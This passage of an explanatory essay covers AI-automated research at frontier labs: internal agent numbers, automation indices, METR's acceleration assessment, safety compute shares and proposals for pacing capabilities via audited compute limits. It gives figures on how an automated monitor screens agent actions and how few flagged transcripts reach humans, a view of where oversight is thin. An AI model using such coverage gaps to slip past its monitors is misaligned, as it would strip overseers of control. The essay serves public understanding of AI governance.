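A group that didn't want to depend on a large company could also run its agents on an open-weight model. Stanford HAI (2026), an institute that tracks progress in AI, found that the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 3.3 per cent in March 2026, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024. The figures are based on ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Near the top of the scale, that lead is roughly 50 points, so voters would prefer the closed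 model's answer about 57 per cent of the time.

A small difference in accuracy on single answers can become a large one over a long research task. An agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 98 per cent, the chance is 13 per cent.

### What do the large labs keep for themselves?

A lab can use its newest models months before anyone else. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had estimated about half that gain. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but even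 a much smaller gain would give the company an advantage over outsiders, who can't buy access to unreleased models.

The labs also run far more agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. The main experiments in Anthropic's August alignment study used 50, so the company could have run 600 such studies at once if it had enough processors for the experiments. Each of those 50 agents cost $4 an hour in model fees. At that rate, 30,000 agents would cost $120,000 an hour, or about $1 billion a year. Anthropic doesn't pay its own retail prices, so its real bill is probably lower, but no university could pay for anything similar.

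### Who chooses the problems?

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research AI already does. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a prototype R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person gives a high-level prompt and supervises while AI completes most of the task.

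Mint reported that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area in which Claude had reached AL5, the level at which an AI system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution itself. On this scale, then, people still choose the problems, even in work that Claude leads.

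The figure is less precise than it looks. Anthropic calculated it from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that the industry has no standard method, which makes companies hard to compare.

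OpenAI similarly claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and set the company's research priorities. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Choosing a problem gives people less control when they can check little of the work that follows. At Anthropic, an automated monitor examines every agent action before it takes effect. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system reviews the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, which Business Today reports is one or two in every thousand. About 50 of those flagged reach a person, so people see about one in every one to two million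 transcripts through this system, though staff also see what their own agents produce.

Even routine code review has become a bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that Claude was producing code faster than people at Anthropic could review it, which the company described as an example of Amdahl's law.

### Has automation doubled the pace?

A lab could automate much of its research without making faster progress, for example if its agents mostly did unimportant work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, therefore includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company crosses this threshold when capabilities advance twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the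 research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than more compute or other inputs.

In September 2026, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. Outside researchers at METR had already questioned the company's reasoning on this subject in a May review of an earlier risk report (METR, 2026). They concluded that Anthropic's staff survey provided little information about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size, wording and coarse questions.

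Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed Anthropic's estimate of the productivity gain needed to double the pace of progress. Anthropic had reported a fourfold gain, but estimated that doubling the pace would take a gain about ten times as large. Redwood, a non-profit that studies AI safety, guessed that making researchers five times as fast would be enough, and a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project suggests about eight times. If either figure is close, a real fourfold gain would have brought Anthropic much nearer to the threshold than it believed, so Redwood suspected that the fourfold figure was too high.

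The first detailed outside evidence came in November 2026, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staffing data and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the result depends a good deal on the analysis:

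| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other labs | 1.4 times |

The last two rows come from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), which also gives METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and would have raised the pace to about 1.7 on its own. That is less than double, so METR's estimate doesn't clearly contradict what Anthropic said in September.

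It does suggest that Anthropic had been too cautious. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

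Staff estimates of a twelvefold productivity gain are compatible with a doubling of overall progress. By Amdahl's law, this would happen if AI sped up 55 per cent of the work twelvefold and left the rest unchanged. If the other 45 per cent includes waiting for experiments, compute would limit further acceleration. But METR saw no sign that a shortage of data, better algorithms or compute for experiments would stop capabilities from advancing over the next 12 months. It changed its view of these limits several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its current one.

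Outsiders cannot check that part of the analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The agreement did let METR disclose that redactions had occurred. METR takes no payment from the labs, though they give it access to their models. The evidence is therefore no longer entirely self-reported, but the data still come from Anthropic, and the public has seen only some of them.

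Unreleased models make it hard to defend the view that progress has been steady apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that someone who looked only at released models could reach that view. An outside alignment group therefore can't easily tell how much time it has.

The doubling also applies only to capabilities. METR measured performance on well-specified tasks. There is no comparable index for alignment research, so Anthropic's alignment work may have accelerated just as much or hardly at all.

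### How much of the compute goes to safety?

In 2023, OpenAI promised its alignment project a fifth of the compute it had secured by then. Leike resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share.

Anthropic has published a measurement of the share of its research compute that went to safety, but only for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Mint reported that safety work received about 6 per cent of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the compute for AI-driven research.

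Business Today reports that Anthropic considers both figures conservative and warns that compute is an imperfect measure of effort, since some safety research depends more on people than on processors. That fits the view that progress in alignment is limited by ideas. A group of philosophers could spend a year on a safety problem and use almost no compute. But this would be a weak excuse for giving safety a low share of compute if loops can turn compute into alignment results, as Anthropic's own studies suggest they can for problems with a usable score.

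A large lab could do more alignment research than all the outside groups together while devoting most of its resources to capabilities. If 12 per cent of the 30,000 agents worked on safety, there would be 3,600 of them, 400 times as many as the nine in the April study. This is only a rough guide, because the 12 per cent is a share of compute, not of agents.

### Keeping research tools private

To stop capabilities researchers from adopting their tools, Kees and Janus proposed in *Cyborgism* that developers avoid public demonstrations and tools that are useful straight out of the box. If this wasn't enough, developers could keep parts of the work secret and restrict access. Kees and Janus also said developers should be willing to shut the project down if the risks became too great.

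They admitted that the most useful tools would be the hardest to confine. A tool can't do much for alignment unless many researchers learn to use it, and any of them might pass it on.

Secrecy also requires every group with a similar tool to cooperate. Suppose ten groups develop one independently and each has a 10 per cent chance of deciding to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 65 per cent. Kees and Janus worried about this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, across their field.

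The history of evolutionary code search suggests that keeping a method private at best delays others from reproducing it. Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve without releasing its code, and other developers had open-source versions running before the end of the year.

Labs now use the same strategy to protect capabilities research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment. He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and expose commercially sensitive information. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. If he is right, secrecy slows competitors, but it also keeps the most effective research methods from outside alignment groups that could use them.

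### Giving outsiders more compute

Governments and donors could pay for outside groups to run their own loops. The UK AI Security Institute started one such fund, the Alignment Project, with £15 million in July 2025, and it offers cloud computing as well as money.

Grants could fund a lot of research on outcome-gradable problems. At $22 per agent-hour, the full cost in Anthropic's April study, $1 million would run five agents around the clock for a year, or pay for about 55 studies of the same size. Different groups would probably choose different problems and evaluators, which would help counter agents' tendency to converge on similar ideas.

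Funding doesn't give outside groups access to unreleased models. If a new kind of misbehaviour first appears in a lab's internal systems, they can't study it directly until the lab releases the model or publishes its findings. Most of the fuzzier alignment questions also need people who can judge the answers, and a grant for processors doesn't train those people.

Labs can give outsiders access, as Anthropic did when METR spent 11 weeks there. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They will verify safety practices, report incidents and track figures like the share of compute that goes to safety. Their role is supervision rather than alignment research, but similar terms would let outside researchers run experiments on unreleased models. The company would have to trust these researchers with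 its secrets, and they would have to accept some limits on publication.

### Reserving agents for safety work

A lab could instead guarantee that a fixed share of its own agents works on alignment. Because the current share is small, even a large proportional increase would take relatively few agents away from capabilities research.

Suppose again that 3,600 of Anthropic's 30,000 agents work on safety. Doubling that to 7,200 would reduce the number working on everything else from 26,400 to 22,800, or by 14 per cent. Their output would probably fall by less, because extra agents bring diminishing returns. If output grows with the square root of the number of agents, safety research would produce 41 per cent more and other research 7 per cent less.

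This assumes that the additional safety agents have useful work to do, but agents in Anthropic's August study sometimes stopped improving long before their time ran out. Once agents have exhausted what their evaluator can measure, they need a better evaluator before more agents would be useful. A sensible lab would therefore use some of the reserved labour to build and test evaluators, which people would still have to check.

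The main objection, as OpenAI's experience suggests, is that a company can withdraw or quietly ignore its own promise. A guarantee would mean more if outsiders could verify it, but they would also need to know what counts as safety work. Reducing hallucinations, for example, makes a model both safer and easier to sell, so a company under commercial pressure could meet its target by relabelling product improvements as safety work.

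### Choosing which fields to automate first

Research could go through the same stages as chess, where people were at first better than computers, then teams of people and computers were better than either alone, and finally people had nothing left to add. A broader proposal is for alignment research to reach the middle stage well before capabilities research does. This would be safer because people would have powerful help with alignment while AI development still moved at a human pace.

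Governments and companies might agree on limits in time if AI became good at helping them negotiate before it became good at designing new models. Supporters of this approach recommend practising now with teams of people and AI, since the middle stage could be short.

But it is hard to predict which field AI will transform next, let alone control it. If alignment and capabilities research need the same general skills, as Mowshowitz argued, a lab can't easily automate one without the other. At Anthropic, safety gets 12 per cent of the compute used in AI-driven research, compared with 6 per cent overall. This is only weak evidence that a lab can tilt automation towards alignment, because the overall figure may include large training runs that no safety project needs.

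### Limiting the compute for capabilities

Labs could also protect alignment research by slowing capabilities research. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a system that would let several labs in different countries slow or pause frontier development and verify that the others had done the same. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought a lab that stopped alone would only change who was in the lead.

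Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called again for a slower pace on 12 September. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump did not. The METR assessment was already under way and ran until late October, when it still put Anthropic's pace at about twice that of the earlier period. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* highlighted the contrast between Amodei's call and the company's pace. A few weeks is too short to judge whether the company meant to slow down, but the episode illustrates why proposals for pacing rely on measurements instead of statements.

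The most detailed of these comes from Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They would let companies keep all their processors but limit how much they use to improve capabilities. It would work like this:

1. The company logs every job on its processors, with its owner, the hardware, the time and the code or data involved.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into one unit and uses AI and human reviewers to classify each job as capabilities work or not.
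3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of a random sample of projects that it classified as not capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the result.

In their example, a company with no limit uses 66 per cent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 per cent for serving customers. Other research gets 4 per cent, and the rest goes to misuse monitoring or sits idle. With the limit, capabilities research falls to 20 per cent and serving customers rises to 51 per cent, so about 70 per cent of the compute that the limit frees goes to customers. This would make the limit easier for companies to accept, since they could earn money from the processors, but it wouldn't automatically give alignment research much more compute.

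Dean and Larsen concede that a determined company could evade the basic version. A lab could use processors that the audit doesn't cover, or classify capabilities research as something else. It could do this without planning to deceive anyone, because every team would have a reason to describe its work in the most convenient way. They think additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. They want the disclosures to carry legal liability, first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial statements.

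Drawing the boundary between the two kinds of work is the hardest part. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They prefer to exempt some activities, so that companies can use the spare compute for safety and the public can keep using the models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count a harmless project as capabilities work than exempt one that advances capabilities.

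This caution could restrict some of the automated alignment research that the limit is supposed to protect. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities. A better way to train a strong model with a weak teacher could fall into that category, because companies could use it to train more capable products. Agents that searched for such methods would then compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same 20 per cent. A narrower definition of capabilities would protect this research, but it would also make it easier for companies to disguise capabilities work as safety.

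Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use very little compute as negligible, so a researcher who steers a base model by hand could continue in either field, as could a small group testing ideas at a few dollars each. The limit would mostly affect large experiments and large numbers of agents, making capabilities research more compute-bound than it is now. A capabilities team could then test fewer ideas, so extra ideas would be worth less to it, but a tool that could pick out the best ones before testing would be more useful.
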